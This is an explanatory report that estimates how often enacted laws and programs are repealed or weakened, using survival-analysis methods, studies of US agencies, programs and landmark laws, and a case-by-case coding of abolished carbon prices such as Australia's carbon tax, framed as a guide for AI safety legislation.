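# How often organized opposition undoes enacted laws, and what this suggests for AI safety laws

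## What counts as undoing a law, and how is a rate of repeal measured?

Repeal is the formal removal of a law by a legislature. Opponents can also end a law in other ways, so anyone measuring how long laws last must first decide what counts as an ending. Australia's legislators abolished the carbon tax in July 2014 by repealing all six Acts that had set it up, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Clean Energy Legislation (Carbon Tax Repeal) Bill 2014* (2014). Companies still had to pay for emissions from the previous two financial years, but not for later ones. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 included a mandate that most people carry health insurance or pay a penalty. In December 2017, Congress cut the penalty to zero, starting with tax year 2019, but did not repeal the mandate. The law still requires taxpayers to have coverage or an exemption, according to *Questions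 and answers on the individual shared responsibility provision*, guidance from the IRS, the federal tax agency.

A count of formal repeals would record the carbon tax as repealed and the individual health insurance mandate as surviving. The mandate's requirement, penalty clause and exemptions are all still in statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Individual Mandate for Health Insurance Coverage*, but people who ignore the requirement no longer owe a federal penalty. Sorting laws into five outcomes therefore describes what happened to them better than sorting them into repealed and surviving.

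| Outcome | What happens to the law | In a count of formal repeals? |
|---|---|---|
| Abolished | The law goes, and nothing comparable replaces it | Yes |
| Replaced by a weaker law | The law goes, and a narrower one on the same subject takes its place | Yes, though some duties continue |
| Disabled | The text stays on the books without its penalty, funding or enforcement | No |
| Weakened or postponed | The core remains, but with fewer duties or a later start | No |
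| Intact | The law operates as enacted, or in a stronger form | No |

Telling these outcomes apart takes some judgment. Australia's carbon tax seems better labeled "abolished" than "replaced," although the government planned to put a taxpayer-financed fund in its place, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Australia repeals carbon tax legislation* reported. A fund that pays companies to use cleaner energy doesn't put a price on anyone's emissions, as the tax did.

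Formal repeal is also the hardest route, which is a reason to expect opponents to try others. In *Undoing Past Policies*, the political scientist Jordan Ragusa describes a study in which he and Nathaniel Birkhead sorted every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years into reauthorizations, amendments, appropriations, repeals and new laws. Repeals were the least likely of the five to pass either chamber. One reason Ragusa offers is that a repeal leaves little to bargain over, because the old law either stays or goes, while sponsors of a new law can adjust its terms until they have a majority. He also notes that Congress can get much the same result by amending a law, withholding its funding or letting its authorization lapse. For example, Congress cut the Affordable Care Act's mandate penalty to zero by amendment after failing to repeal the act outright.

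Researchers on European policy use a wider term, *policy dismantling*, which in *Dismantling Public Policy* (Bauer, Jordan and colleagues, 2012) covers everything from a small cut to complete removal. In *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, Gravey and Jordan (2016) followed 19 families of EU environmental laws that governments or the European Commission had openly marked for cutting between 1992 and 2014, and coded each change as a cut, an expansion or no change. Sixteen of the 19, or 84%, were cut at least once, but cuts were less frequent overall than either expansion or no change. EU environmental law therefore appears to be in retreat if any cut counts as dismantling, but the balance of changes suggests nearly the opposite.

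### Opposition, and the forms it takes

*Organized opposition* (or counter-mobilization) is a sustained effort by firms, parties or citizens' groups to undo or weaken an enacted law. The term is narrower than "policy backlash", which Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, uses for any widely noticed resistance to an actual or attempted change in policy. His examples include spontaneous protests and the reaction against a US bill to cap and trade carbon emissions, which never became law and so could not be repealed.

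A *repeal drive* is a public campaign whose stated aim is to remove a particular law, whether or not it succeeds. Plenty of organized opposition never becomes a repeal drive. For example, a trade association that wants a later start date and a few exemptions doesn't need to ask for repeal, and may prefer to avoid the attention that asking would bring.

Opponents can attack a law through preemption or a veto referendum. *Preemption* occurs when a higher level of government overrides state or local law. A preempted state law usually stays in the state's code, but officials can no longer enforce it, so preemption will mostly fall under "disabled". A *veto referendum* is a popular vote, forced by petition, on whether to keep a law that a legislature has just passed. It can void a law before it takes effect.

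### From a list of cases to a yearly rate

A *base rate* is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred, used as a starting estimate for a new case. The cases chosen for comparison are the *reference class*. Someone estimating the prospects of a new AI safety law in a US state could compare it with all state laws, with state laws that regulate a technology, or with state laws that an industry has campaigned to remove. These classes will give different base rates. The widest class has the most cases, but they resemble the new law least, and the narrowest may contain only a handful of laws. Statistics alone cannot settle the choice. The choice also matters when judging whether a study is biased, and *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, treats the appropriate frame of comparison as crucial to that judgment.

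The share of laws undone also means little without a time period, since losing a quarter of them would be alarming over three years but unremarkable over sixty. Medical statisticians faced the same problem in studies of patients, and political scientists have borrowed their methods. Ragusa and Birkhead used them to study major repeals by Congress, as they explain in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*

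The methods use two quantities, which *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) describes for cancer research. *Survival* is the probability that a case lasts from the starting point to a given later time. The *hazard* is the probability that the event happens at a given time to a case that has lasted until then. For laws, a convenient measure of the hazard is the chance that a law still in force is undone in a given year.

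Suppose that a researcher finds 20 comparable laws. Opponents got three of them repealed, after four, five and six years, and the other 17 are still in force and have been running for five years on average. The three repealed laws contribute 15 years of exposure and the survivors 85, which makes 100 *law-years* (one law in force for one year). The hazard is then

3 repeals ÷ 100 law-years = 0.03, or 3% a year.

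The chance that a law survives a number of years is the product of its chances of surviving each year. A law with a 97% chance of lasting each year has a 0.97^10, or about 74%, chance of lasting ten years. In the same data, 3 of 20 laws were undone, which would suggest that 85% survive. That figure is too high because most of the 17 surviving laws are less than ten years old.

Small differences in the yearly hazard of repeal lead to large differences in how many laws survive. At 1% a year, about 90% of laws last ten years and 82% last twenty. At 5%, about 60% last ten years and 36% last twenty.

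An estimate based on only three repeals is also very imprecise. The usual 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the same 100 law-years are compatible with a hazard between 0.6% and 8.8% a year, and with ten-year survival between 94% and 40%. The precision of the estimate depends more on the number of repeals than on the number of laws studied.

The calculation assumed that the hazard stays the same every year, but it can change. Clark and colleagues give examples of hazards that rise, that fall, and that rise and then fall; patients recovering from surgery, for instance, face most of their danger early. Laws seem to follow a similar pattern. Ragusa finds that repeals are most likely within ten years of passage and attributes the later decline to *entrenchment*, the process by which a law becomes harder to remove as people, firms and agencies come to depend on it.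 If half of the 100 law-years came from young laws with a hazard of 5% and half from old laws with a hazard of 1%, the average would still be 3%, but a new law's chance of lasting ten years would be 60% rather than 74%. An average over laws of all ages will therefore tend to understate a new law's risk of repeal.

### Laws whose end nobody has seen

The 17 surviving laws in the example are *censored*, meaning that their full lifetimes are unknown because they may still be undone. Box-Steffensmeier and Jones, in *Event History Modeling*, illustrate the problem with records of military interventions that stop at the end of 1988. An American intervention in Panama had lasted 274 days by then and was still going on. Dropping it would discard the fact that it lasted at least that long, and recording it as over after 274 days would be false. The hazard calculation avoids both errors by adding a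 censored law's observed years to the denominator and nothing to the numerator.

This works only if the reason a case leaves the study is unrelated to what would have happened to it next. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who violate this condition by leaving a drug trial because they are getting worse. Ending a study of laws on a set date doesn't violate it, but counting only formal repeals and no longer following a law once Congress has disabled it does. The disabled laws were among those most at risk, and opponents who have already reduced a penalty to zero have less reason to keep fighting for repeal. It is better to count disabling as a separate event.

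Researchers must also decide when to start measuring how long a law survives, which Box-Steffensmeier and Jones call a matter of theory, not statistics. Measuring from the date a law takes effect excludes every law that voters reject before that date in a veto referendum, while measuring from enactment includes them.

### Famous repeals and the missing denominator

People who argue about whether laws last tend to cite the cases they remember, and those are few. To identify the major American repeal drives since 1900, successful or not, Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, used Ragusa and Birkhead's count of *New York Times* articles containing both "Congress" and "repeal". Five peaks, each lasting six months or more, stand far above the rest. One concerned foreign policy in 1939, and the other four came from three domestic fights: Prohibition, the Taft–Hartley labor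 law of 1947, and the Affordable Care Act. Party platforms since 1900 contain several dozen further calls for repeal, most of them now forgotten.

Of the three great repeal drives, only the one against Prohibition succeeded, in 1933. The campaign against Taft–Hartley failed to remove the whole act in 1949 and then narrowed to a single clause, which remains law. The drive against the Affordable Care Act failed in Congress in 2017. Mayhew and Yan chose these cases because they were extreme, so one success in three is not a base rate for repeal, and they do not offer it as one.

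Relying on well-known cases can also make repeal seem rarer than it is. Patashnik, in an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, said that people believe government programs are immortal because they look at programs like Social Security and never see the dull ones that ended. Someone who starts from a well-known repeal, such as that of Australia's carbon tax, will probably make the opposite error and overestimate the danger to a new law. Combining well-known repeals with well-known survivors would not cancel the errors, since nobody knows how many obscure cases of each kind are missing.

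Collecting only repeals also prevents a researcher from explaining them. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) gives an example from development economics. Scholars had studied a few fast-growing economies, such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, and concluded that weak labor unions help growth because all of those governments kept unions weak. Geddes scored labor repression from 1 to 4 across developing countries in general and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed their unions just as often. Similarly, a researcher who finds that a well-funded industry lobby opposed every repealed law has learned little about the causes of repeal until someone checks how many surviving laws faced such a lobby too.

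The denominator for a rate should therefore be every comparable law that faced organized opposition, including those whose opponents achieved nothing. Gravey and Jordan took their cases from official simplification reports and governments' "hit lists", so a law could qualify without having been cut. But they kept only laws that the EU went on to reform at least once, which leaves out targets where the demand led to nothing. This did not matter for their question, which was whether cutting happens at all, but it could inflate a rate. If the lists had also included 19 laws that were left unchanged, the share with any cut would drop from 84% to 42%.

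### The repeal rate is not the effect of opposition

A complete list of opposed laws is enough to calculate their repeal rate, which is the share of them that are undone. Measuring the effect of opposition also requires an estimate of how many of the same laws would have been undone if nobody had organized against them, because the effect is the difference between the two. Game Theory 101's *Selecting on the Dependent Variable* similarly argues that nobody can judge the effectiveness of economic sanctions from cases of sanctions alone.

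Comparing opposed with unopposed laws does not show whether opposition causes repeal, because opponents choose their targets. Imagine 200 laws, of which 60 are vulnerable and 140 are secure. Vulnerable laws have a 30% chance of being undone within ten years, secure laws have a 10% chance, and campaigns make no difference to either. Opponents can see which laws are vulnerable, so they attack 40 of those and only 10 of the secure ones. We would expect 13 of the 50 opposed laws (26%) and 19 of the 150 unopposed laws (13%) to be undone, so opposition would appear to double the risk even though it had no effect.

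Gravey and Jordan report a dismantling rate of 12% for the number of instruments within a law (such as standards and reporting duties), compared with 6% in the 18 reforms that did not follow an open call for cuts. The calls may have had some effect, or governments may have called for cuts where cuts were coming anyway.

Selection can also lower the measured repeal rate. Patashnik (2023), in *Countermobilization*, traces backlash to features of the policies themselves, including the losses they impose. A law that costs an industry a great deal may be worth attacking even when its supporters are strong and repeal is unlikely. A reference class full of such laws would have a low repeal rate even if the campaigns against them were effective. Some of the opposition's effect is also missing from the data. Patashnik (2022) observes that the threat of a backlash can make policymakers timid, and a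 bill weakened before passage to placate its opponents may later be counted as a law that survived intact.

The repeal rate among opposed laws is the right figure for forecasting whether a law will be repealed when its opponents have already organized, even if we don't know what effect their campaigning has. A legislator deciding whether to weaken a bill to avoid industry opposition needs to know how much that opposition would change the chance of repeal. Estimating this would require comparing laws that attracted or escaped opposition for reasons unrelated to their strength.

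## How often are laws and government programs ended, whether or not they are opposed?

Political scientists have counted endings among several hundred government agencies, about two thousand federal programs and several sets of laws. The main studies did not record whether anyone campaigned against each one, so they provide a background rate to compare with the repeal rate of opposed laws. The yearly rates they found range from about 0.2% to about 8%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each researcher counted as an ending.

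### Agencies

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* (1976) is the classic count of agency endings. It compared the agencies within US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973 and found 27 endings among 421 agencies, according to *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002). That is 6%, but this figure is too low because the 421 include agencies founded after 1923 only if they were still running in 1973. Agencies that opened and closed between those years are missing. All 27 endings were among the agencies already running in 1923. About 15% of those agencies ended over the 50 years, or 0.3% a year.

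Lewis avoided the problem by listing the agencies that the federal government created from 1946 to 1997, whether or not they lasted. His source was the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of closed agencies. He left out advisory, multilateral, educational and research bodies, which gave him 426 agencies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* correctly gives this as 59%, although Lewis's article prints 62%. His agencies contributed 6,550 agency-years of exposure, so the hazard is

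251 endings ÷ 6,550 agency-years = 0.038, or 3.8% a year.

At that rate about 32% of agencies would end within ten years, compared with 3% at Kaufman's rate.

Lewis's definition of an ending explains part of the difference. He counted an agency as ended if it closed and all its functions stopped, or if its name, location and functions all changed while its staff and some of its work carried on. He did not count a change of name alone or a transfer of the whole agency to a new parent organization. In 1995, for example, Congress closed the Bureau of Mines and dropped most of its work. It also ended the National Biological Service, but moved most of that agency's staff and functions to the US Geological Survey. When Congress eliminated the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had regulated railroads and trucking, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining functions,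 so railroads still had a federal regulator. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law has authorized it, so 3.8% a year is surely well above the rate at which the underlying policies disappeared.

Libgober (2020) calls such questions of definition the main difficulty in measuring how often agencies survive. Kaufman tended to follow an agency's staff and their work, so he could count it as surviving even when the legal entity had ended. Many of his agencies were also already old in 1923, which favored their survival, and all were in executive departments, where agencies may be safer than independent commissions.

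Lewis also tested whether agencies are at more risk when their opponents hold power. He had no record of campaigns, so he used party control as a substitute, assuming that each party is more likely to close agencies created under the other. An agency's yearly risk of closure was about 67% higher when the president was from the other party, which was the case in about 46% of agency-years. The average of 3.8% therefore corresponds to roughly 2.9% a year under a president from the same party and 4.9% under one from the other party. The risk was greatest for agencies created when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, if the other party later controlled both. Those agencies were about 20% less likely to survive ten years.

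Agencies that Congress created by statute were also about half as likely to end as those that presidents or departments created by order, which a later president can undo without Congress. Since statutory agencies account for about half of the agency-years, probably about 2.4% of them ended each year, or about 22% over ten years. These figures are rough because Lewis's comparison also adjusts for war, unemployment and agency size, but they are a better guide to institutions based on legislation than the average over all agencies.

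*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) reanalyzed these data after removing temporary agencies and correcting some entries. It counted 227 endings among 398 agencies, or about 3.6% a year. It reports a median survival time of 12 years, but this appears to be the median time observed, including agencies still running in 1997, so it shouldn't be read as a typical lifetime. At a steady 3.6% a year, half of the agencies would end within about 19 years.

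Carpenter and Lewis mainly studied how the hazard changes with an agency's age. An older theory held that agencies are most likely to be closed when they are new and grow steadily safer as they win loyal clients. Carpenter and Lewis proposed that politicians create an agency without knowing how well it will perform, then learn from occasional scandals and failures. Closing it is costly and hard to reverse, so politicians wait for more evidence even when closing it looks slightly better than keeping it. Under this model, the hazard starts near zero, rises as bad news accumulates, and falls once the worst agencies have been closed. The estimated hazard began above zero, peaked at about five years, and then declined unevenly. It rose again at 28 years, but this may only reflect how few agencies were observed at that age.

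### Federal programs

One agency can run dozens of programs and one law can set up several, so the death of a program is a smaller event than the death of an agency or a law. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed all 2,059 federal domestic programs established between 1971 and 2003. Unlike Lewis, they recorded deaths and restructurings separately.

Separating programs that were ended from those that were restructured makes a large difference. Eric Patashnik summarized their findings in his Niskanen Center interview, saying that in each of its first ten years, a program has a 4–5% chance of being restructured or ended, but only a 1% chance of being ended. If those rates hold steady, 34–40% of programs will have been restructured or ended after ten years, and about 10% will have been ended. Including restructurings brings the yearly rate close to Lewis's figure for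 agencies, although agencies and programs are different and the match may be partly luck.

Patashnik reports that about 15% of programs end within 20 years. If 10% end in the first decade, then about 6% of the rest end in the second, or about 0.6% a year. These rates are calculated from rounded numbers, but they fit his statement that programs are less likely to end once they have lasted a decade.

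Berry and colleagues also found that a program was more likely to end, change form or lose funding when the sitting Congress's party makeup differed sharply from that of the Congress that created it. Lewis found a similar pattern for agencies. Neither result shows that an organized campaign was involved. A new majority may close a program because lobbyists have spent years attacking it, because the majority's own members never liked it, or to pay for something else.

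### Landmark laws

Jordan Ragusa studied a smaller and more prominent group, landmark federal laws enacted from 1951 to 2006, and estimated their chance of repeal in each two-year Congress after passage. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Handicapping GOP prospects of repealing Obamacare in the 114th Congress*, he explains that this chance rises until the fifth Congress, ten years after enactment, and then falls. After about 20 Congresses, or 40 years, it is 4%. If that figure is a chance per Congress, it equals about 2% a year, or 18% over ten years, for laws that are already old, and the rate is higher for younger laws.

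Ragusa's count includes repeals of parts of laws, so these numbers are not directly comparable with the much lower 1% of programs that end each year. He stresses that Congress rarely repeals an entire law. It more often removes single provisions, many of them a tiny fraction of the original act. Even the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, which expanded health insurance for older Americans and which Congress largely dismantled a year later, left some elements in force. Of the five outcomes used in this report, most of Ragusa's repeals would therefore fall under "weakened or postponed", and only a few under "abolished".

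Major repeals by Congress are uncommon. A later count, in Ragusa and Birkhead's *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. According to their LegBranch article, repeals come in bursts, mostly when a united party has returned to power after a long time in the minority. The count of 89 doesn't give the yearly chance that a law is repealed, because it doesn't include the number of laws that Congress could have repealed.

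*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) uses a still wider definition. It examines how long significant laws last before Congress amends them, counting amendments that strengthen a law as well as those that weaken it. A law that Congress expands after three years has the same lifetime in the data as one it guts after three years. The results bear on how stable the original bargain is, but can't be converted into a rate of reversal.

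They found that laws passed by diverse coalitions are less durable than laws passed by strong, unified ones. Laws passed under divided government, with different parties controlling Congress and the presidency, were amended sooner, as their project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, also states. This may seem surprising, since both parties agreed to these laws. It is possibly because a unified majority can write the law it wants and protect it from later changes, while a compromise leaves both sides with provisions they want to change. The finding doesn't tell us whether bipartisan laws are more likely to be repealed.

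### Does the danger really fall with age?

In the federal studies, the risk of being ended changes with age in a similar way. It is highest at around five years for agencies, at around ten years for landmark laws, and during the first decade for programs. Entrenchment would explain why the risk later falls. Ragusa attributes the early rise to flaws that appear as officials put a law into effect, which lead legislators to revisit it.

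The average hazard can also fall without any law becoming safer, because weak laws are repealed sooner and strong ones make up a growing share of those that remain. Suppose that half of a group of new laws are weak, with a steady 6% chance of repeal each year, and half are strong, with a steady 1% chance. The average hazard starts at 3.5%. After 20 years, about 29% of the weak laws and 82% of the strong ones remain, so the average hazard among the surviving laws has dropped to 2.3%.

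The distinction matters little to a forecaster, because a law that has lasted 20 years is safer under either explanation. It matters more to a legislator who hopes that delaying repeal for ten years will make a law secure. Delay would work if laws gain defenders as they age, but not if the old laws in the data were simply strong from the start. Sorting alone also can't explain why the hazard rises during the first years. Some other process must contribute, such as learning or the time opponents need to win power. Carpenter and Lewis included changes of party control in their models to allow for the second possibility.

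### Policies decided by close votes

The studies above follow only policies that passed, so they can't show what would have happened if those policies had failed. Some would have been adopted a few years later anyway. To address this, Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford University, used a dataset of more than 800 state policies that US voters have narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reproduces his paper's abstract, and Freitas-Groff's *How long do policy changes matter?* describes the results at more length.

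He used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. His cases were referendums whose results fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%. Measures with 50.4% and 49.6% support should be alike on average in their popularity, subject and opponents, but only the first become law. Researchers estimate the outcome at the threshold from each side and treat the difference as the effect of passing. Here the outcome is whether the policy, or some version of it, is in place a given number of years later.

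A century after the vote, just under 80% of the narrowly passed policies were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Passing a policy therefore raised the chance that a state had it 100 years later by about 40 percentage points. Freitas-Groff found gaps of more than 40 points at 20 and 40 years.

The gap between the shares of passed and failed policies in place starts at 100 points, when every passed policy is in place and no failed one is, and shrinks to about 40. This doesn't mean that 60% of passed policies were repealed, because only about 20 points of the shrinkage come from passed policies that are no longer in force. The other 40 come from failed policies that states adopted later, many of them in the first few years or decades.

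The figure for policies that passed is the relevant one for how long enacted laws last. If just under 80% remain after 100 years, the average net loss is a little over 0.2% a year, or about 2% in ten years. The loss is net because a state could repeal a policy and later bring it back. Losses in the first decade may well have been higher than 2%, as they were for federal programs. The 100-year figure can come only from referendums in the early twentieth century, when states were deciding different questions from those they face now.

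Another limit of the measure is that a policy counts as in place if a version of it survives, so a law that opponents have weakened can still count as surviving. Freitas-Groff doesn't estimate how many policies operate as voters approved them, or compare policies that faced repeal drives with those that did not.

Most of the obvious objections to his result are weak. He found no sign that larger policies persist less, whether he measured size by his own ratings of impact or by official estimates of fiscal cost. This suggests that the surviving policies were not merely trivial ones that nobody bothered to remove. Leaving out obsolete policies made the effect of passing larger, because states often strike such policies from the books. The results were similar across topics and across the political spectrum, although he had too few cases on any single subject, such as pollution, to rule out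 a different pattern there.

Results from close votes may not apply to policies with wide support, which are more likely to pass eventually even if they fail the first time. In a simulation added to a later draft, Freitas-Groff found that the effect of passing was about 25% smaller after 100 years for policies with more than 55% support. This suggests that passage makes less difference for popular policies, but it is not evidence that states repeal them more often.

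Policies that directly affected more people, or that received more news coverage before the election, persisted less. Freitas-Groff thinks most policies last because people stop paying attention to them after the vote. He found no sign that voters changed their minds after a policy passed or that policies built their own support over time. This conflicts with the usual account of entrenchment, at least for state referendums, and makes it harder to assume that a law is safe merely because it has been in force for a while.

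### Outside the United States

Freitas-Groff also collected referendums from other countries and a sample of bills in Congress. Both samples are smaller and cover shorter periods, but he reports similar persistence. Proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, which suggests that the difference between passing and failing is smaller when legislators can negotiate the terms.

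The best European comparison is Gravey and Jordan's finding that the EU cut 16 of 19 families of environmental laws at least once in 22 years. If all 19 were in force for the whole period, a family that had not yet been cut had about an 8% chance of being cut each year, or 57% within ten years. The yearly rate would be higher if some of the laws began later. But the sample included only laws that had been declared targets for cuts, so the average EU environmental law was probably much safer.

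### Comparing the yearly rates

The table converts the results to a common scale, assuming that the chance of being ended each year stayed constant over the period shown. Kaufman's row covers only the agencies that existed in 1923. The table omits Maltzman and Shipan's results because their count includes amendments that strengthened a law.

| Study | What counts as an ending | Yearly rate | Share within ten years |
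|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas-Groff, in *How long do policy changes matter?* | No version of a narrowly passed state policy is in place | 0.2% | 2% |
| Kaufman | A federal agency from 1923 has gone by 1973 | 0.3% | 3% |
| Berry and colleagues | A federal program in its first decade dies | 1% | 10% |
| Ragusa, in The Christian Science Monitor | Congress repeals any part of a landmark law about 40 years old | 2% | 18% |
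| Carpenter and Lewis | A federal agency closes or loses its identity | 3.6% | 31% |
| Lewis | The same, with temporary agencies included | 3.8% | 32% |
| Berry and colleagues | A federal program in its first decade dies or changes form | 4–5% | 34–40% |
| Gravey and Jordan | The EU makes any cut to a family of laws already marked for cutting | about 8% | 57% |

The two rows from Berry and colleagues are the clearest evidence that the rates vary because of how studies define an ending. Both rows cover the same programs over the same years, but counting restructurings as well as deaths multiplies the rate by four or five. A similar difference in definitions probably explains the gap between Kaufman's and Lewis's rates, although the agencies they studied also differed in age and type.

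The rows with the strictest definitions show rates of 1% a year or less. They probably come closest to the rate at which policies are abolished with nothing comparable in their place, but none measures exactly that for ordinary statutes. A program can end without a repeal, since Congress can stop funding it and leave the authorizing law in place. Ordinary state laws may be easier to remove than Freitas-Groff's 0.2% for state referendums suggests, because some of those referendums amend a state constitution, which legislators usually can't change back without another popular vote.

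Differences in prominence also make the rates differ, though not always in the same direction. Ragusa chose laws for their importance, and important laws have more provisions to repeal and more people watching them. Freitas-Groff's finding on news coverage likewise suggests that obscurity protects a policy. But obscurity did not protect the Office of Technology Assessment, a small agency that advised Congress on science until 1995. The new Republican majority wanted to show that it could close an agency. *The Death of an Agency* (Bimber 1998) shows that Congress chose this one because its tiny budget, low public visibility and lack of a constituency made it easy to close. A little-known law may therefore last a long time unless lawmakers are looking for something to repeal, in which case it may be among the first repealed.

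## How often have carbon taxes and other carbon prices been abolished?

A carbon price makes emitters pay for the greenhouse gases they release. Governments can levy a carbon tax or set up an emissions trading system, in which companies need tradable permits for their emissions (or for those above a set baseline). The World Bank lists both kinds, including those that have ended, so we can calculate a repeal rate without relying on famous cases. By spring 2026 the list held 100 schemes that had come into force, 13 of which had ended. Five of the 13 were replaced by another carbon price, which leaves seven or eight reversals. The reversal rate is far higher among schemes that faced a repeal drive, but also much less certain.

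### Australia's carbon tax

Before the 2010 election, Australia's Labor prime minister, Julia Gillard, ruled out a carbon tax. The election left her without a majority, and she needed the support of the Greens, who wanted a carbon price, to stay in office. Parliament passed a carbon pricing law in November 2011, and it took effect in July 2012. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, accused Gillard of breaking her promise. Even before the law passed, his party had vowed to repeal it.

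The law applied to facilities that emitted more than 25,000 metric tons a year, mainly power stations and factories, and the government expected it to cover about 60% of national emissions. Companies paid A$23 a ton in the first year and A$24.15 in the second. Households paid indirectly through their electricity bills and got income tax cuts and higher pensions as compensation. The government planned to set the price until July 2015 and then let companies trade a limited number of permits, which is why the World Bank classes the scheme as a trading system although Australians knew it as a tax.

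Industry groups began campaigning early. *Australian Coal Association to fight carbon tax* (Blight 2011) reported that the coal lobby was preparing a A$5 million advertising campaign. A wider alliance, which reportedly included the national chamber of commerce, the Minerals Council and food manufacturers, planned to spend at least A$10 million, according to SBS's *Environmentalist slams carbon 'scare campaign'*. Abbott then made repeal a centerpiece of his 2013 election campaign (Siegel 2014, *Australia's carbon tax repeal set for final showdown*). His coalition won, and repeal became its first order of business, according to *Up and down with climate politics 2013–2016* (Crowley 2017). The law was repealed even though Australians had long supported climate action in opinion polls (Bailey and Bookbinder 2016, *The politics of pricing carbon*).

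Abbott's coalition did not control the Senate, so repeal took three attempts:

- In March 2014, Labor and the Greens defeated nine repeal bills by 33 votes to 29, as SBS's *Senate votes against abolishing carbon tax* reported.
- New senators took their seats in July, and the deciding votes passed to a party led by the mining magnate Clive Palmer. On July 10 his senators helped to defeat a second package by 37 votes to 35, according to Mondaq's *Carbon price stays for now*.
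- Palmer wanted energy companies to pass their savings on to customers, a demand that InDaily's *Carbon tax abolished by Parliament* (2014) describes. The government added this to a third package, which the Senate passed on July 17 by 39 votes to 32, according to National Law Review's *Australia repeals carbon tax* (2014).

The repeal was less complete than the government had wanted. The Parliament of Australia's *Procedural Information Bulletin No. 284* (2014) shows that senators rejected a bill to reverse the income tax cuts that had compensated households for the carbon price. The government left that bill out of the third package, and households kept the cuts. The Senate also set aside a bill to abolish the Climate Change Authority, which still advises the government.

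O'Gorman and Jotzo, in *Impact of the carbon price on Australia’s electricity demand, supply and emissions*, found that emissions in the main eastern electricity market were 8.2% lower over the two years the price was in force than in the two years before. Demand for electricity fell by 3.8% and emissions per unit of electricity by 4.6%. Much of this would have happened anyway. In Mining Monthly's *Despite its demise, the carbon price has cut emissions*, the same researchers attributed a fall of 3–5% to the price and called this a conservative estimate.

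In the year after repeal, national emissions rose by 1.3% and emissions from electricity by 3%, according to Carbon Pulse's *Dirtier energy mix pushes up Australia’s GHG emissions* (2015). One year's change is weak evidence, but we would expect emissions to rise after repeal. The effects were probably small because the price lasted only briefly. RenewEconomy's *One year on from the carbon price, Australia’s emissions rebound is clear* argues that large cuts depend on long-term investment in power generation. Companies that expected Abbott to win had little reason to invest for the long term, so the threat of repeal may have weakened the law even while it was in force.

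Abbott's government replaced the price with a taxpayer-financed fund and also created the Safeguard Mechanism, which set limits, called baselines, on the emissions of large facilities. At first these limits required very little. Power stations connected to the grid could together emit 198 million tons a year, 12% more than the 176.2 million tons they emitted in 2014–15, according to the Clean Energy Regulator's *Electricity sector emissions and generation data 2014–15*.

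Labor returned to power in 2022 and tightened the limits from July 2023. The World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard* now lists the Safeguard Mechanism as a trading system that began in 2023. Its price of A$36 a ton is higher than that of the old carbon tax, but it covers only 26% of national emissions, and companies pay only for what they emit above their baselines. Australia therefore had no working carbon price ten years after the carbon tax took effect, but had a limited one within another year or two. The 2011 law still counts as abolished because nothing comparable replaced it for nine years.

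### Counting every scheme

The number of carbon prices keeps growing, from 80 in 2025 (World Bank, *Global carbon pricing mobilizes over $100 billion for public budgets*, 2025) to 87 in 2026, when they covered about 29% of global emissions (World Bank, *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions*, 2026). But these totals are net of repeals, so an increase of seven could mean seven launches, or ten launches and three repeals.

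The database is more useful because it keeps a row for every scheme that was once in force and has since ended. A scheme enters the count when a government has adopted it in law and emitters have to comply. The World Bank marks it as abolished when it is no longer in place, whatever the reason. The rows give these totals:

| Group | Ever in force | Ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | 52 | 2 | 4% |
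| European Union | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| State, provincial or city | 47 | 11 | 23% |
| **All schemes** | **100** | **13** | **13%** |
| Canada, federal and provincial | 19 | 11 | 58% |
| Rest of the world | 81 | 2 | 2% |

Subnational schemes seem to be about six times as likely to end as national ones, but this is almost entirely because of Canada. Outside Canada, the only schemes that have ended are Australia's national scheme and a state tax in Baja California, Mexico.

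The database doesn't include end dates or reasons, so the ending of each carbon price has to be coded from that price's history. Canada's are complicated because federal and provincial prices overlap. From 2019 the federal government required every province and territory to price carbon at or above a national minimum. Where one didn't, federal law imposed a charge on fuel, a separate price on industrial emissions, or both. A province could therefore repeal its own carbon price and its residents would soon be paying a federal one.

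| Scheme | In force | How it ended | Coded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's carbon tax | 2012–2014 | A new government repealed it | Abolished |
| Ontario's trading system | 2017–2018 | A new government canceled it | Abolished |
| Alberta's consumer levy | 2017–2019 | A new government repealed it | Abolished |
| Canada's federal fuel charge | 2019–2025 | The governing party dropped it | Abolished |
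| British Columbia's carbon tax | 2008–2025 | The governing party dropped it | Abolished |
| Northwest Territories' carbon tax | 2019–2025 | The territory dropped it when the federal charge ended | Abolished |
| Saskatchewan's industrial scheme | 2019–2025 | The province stopped charging | Disabled |
| Taxes in New Brunswick, Newfoundland and Labrador, and Prince Edward Island | 2019 or 2020 to 2023 | The federal fuel charge took over | Merged |
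| Alberta's two earlier industrial schemes | 2007–2018 and 2018–2020 | The province put a new industrial scheme in place of each | Succeeded |
| Baja California's carbon tax | From 2020 | Reason uncertain | Uncertain |

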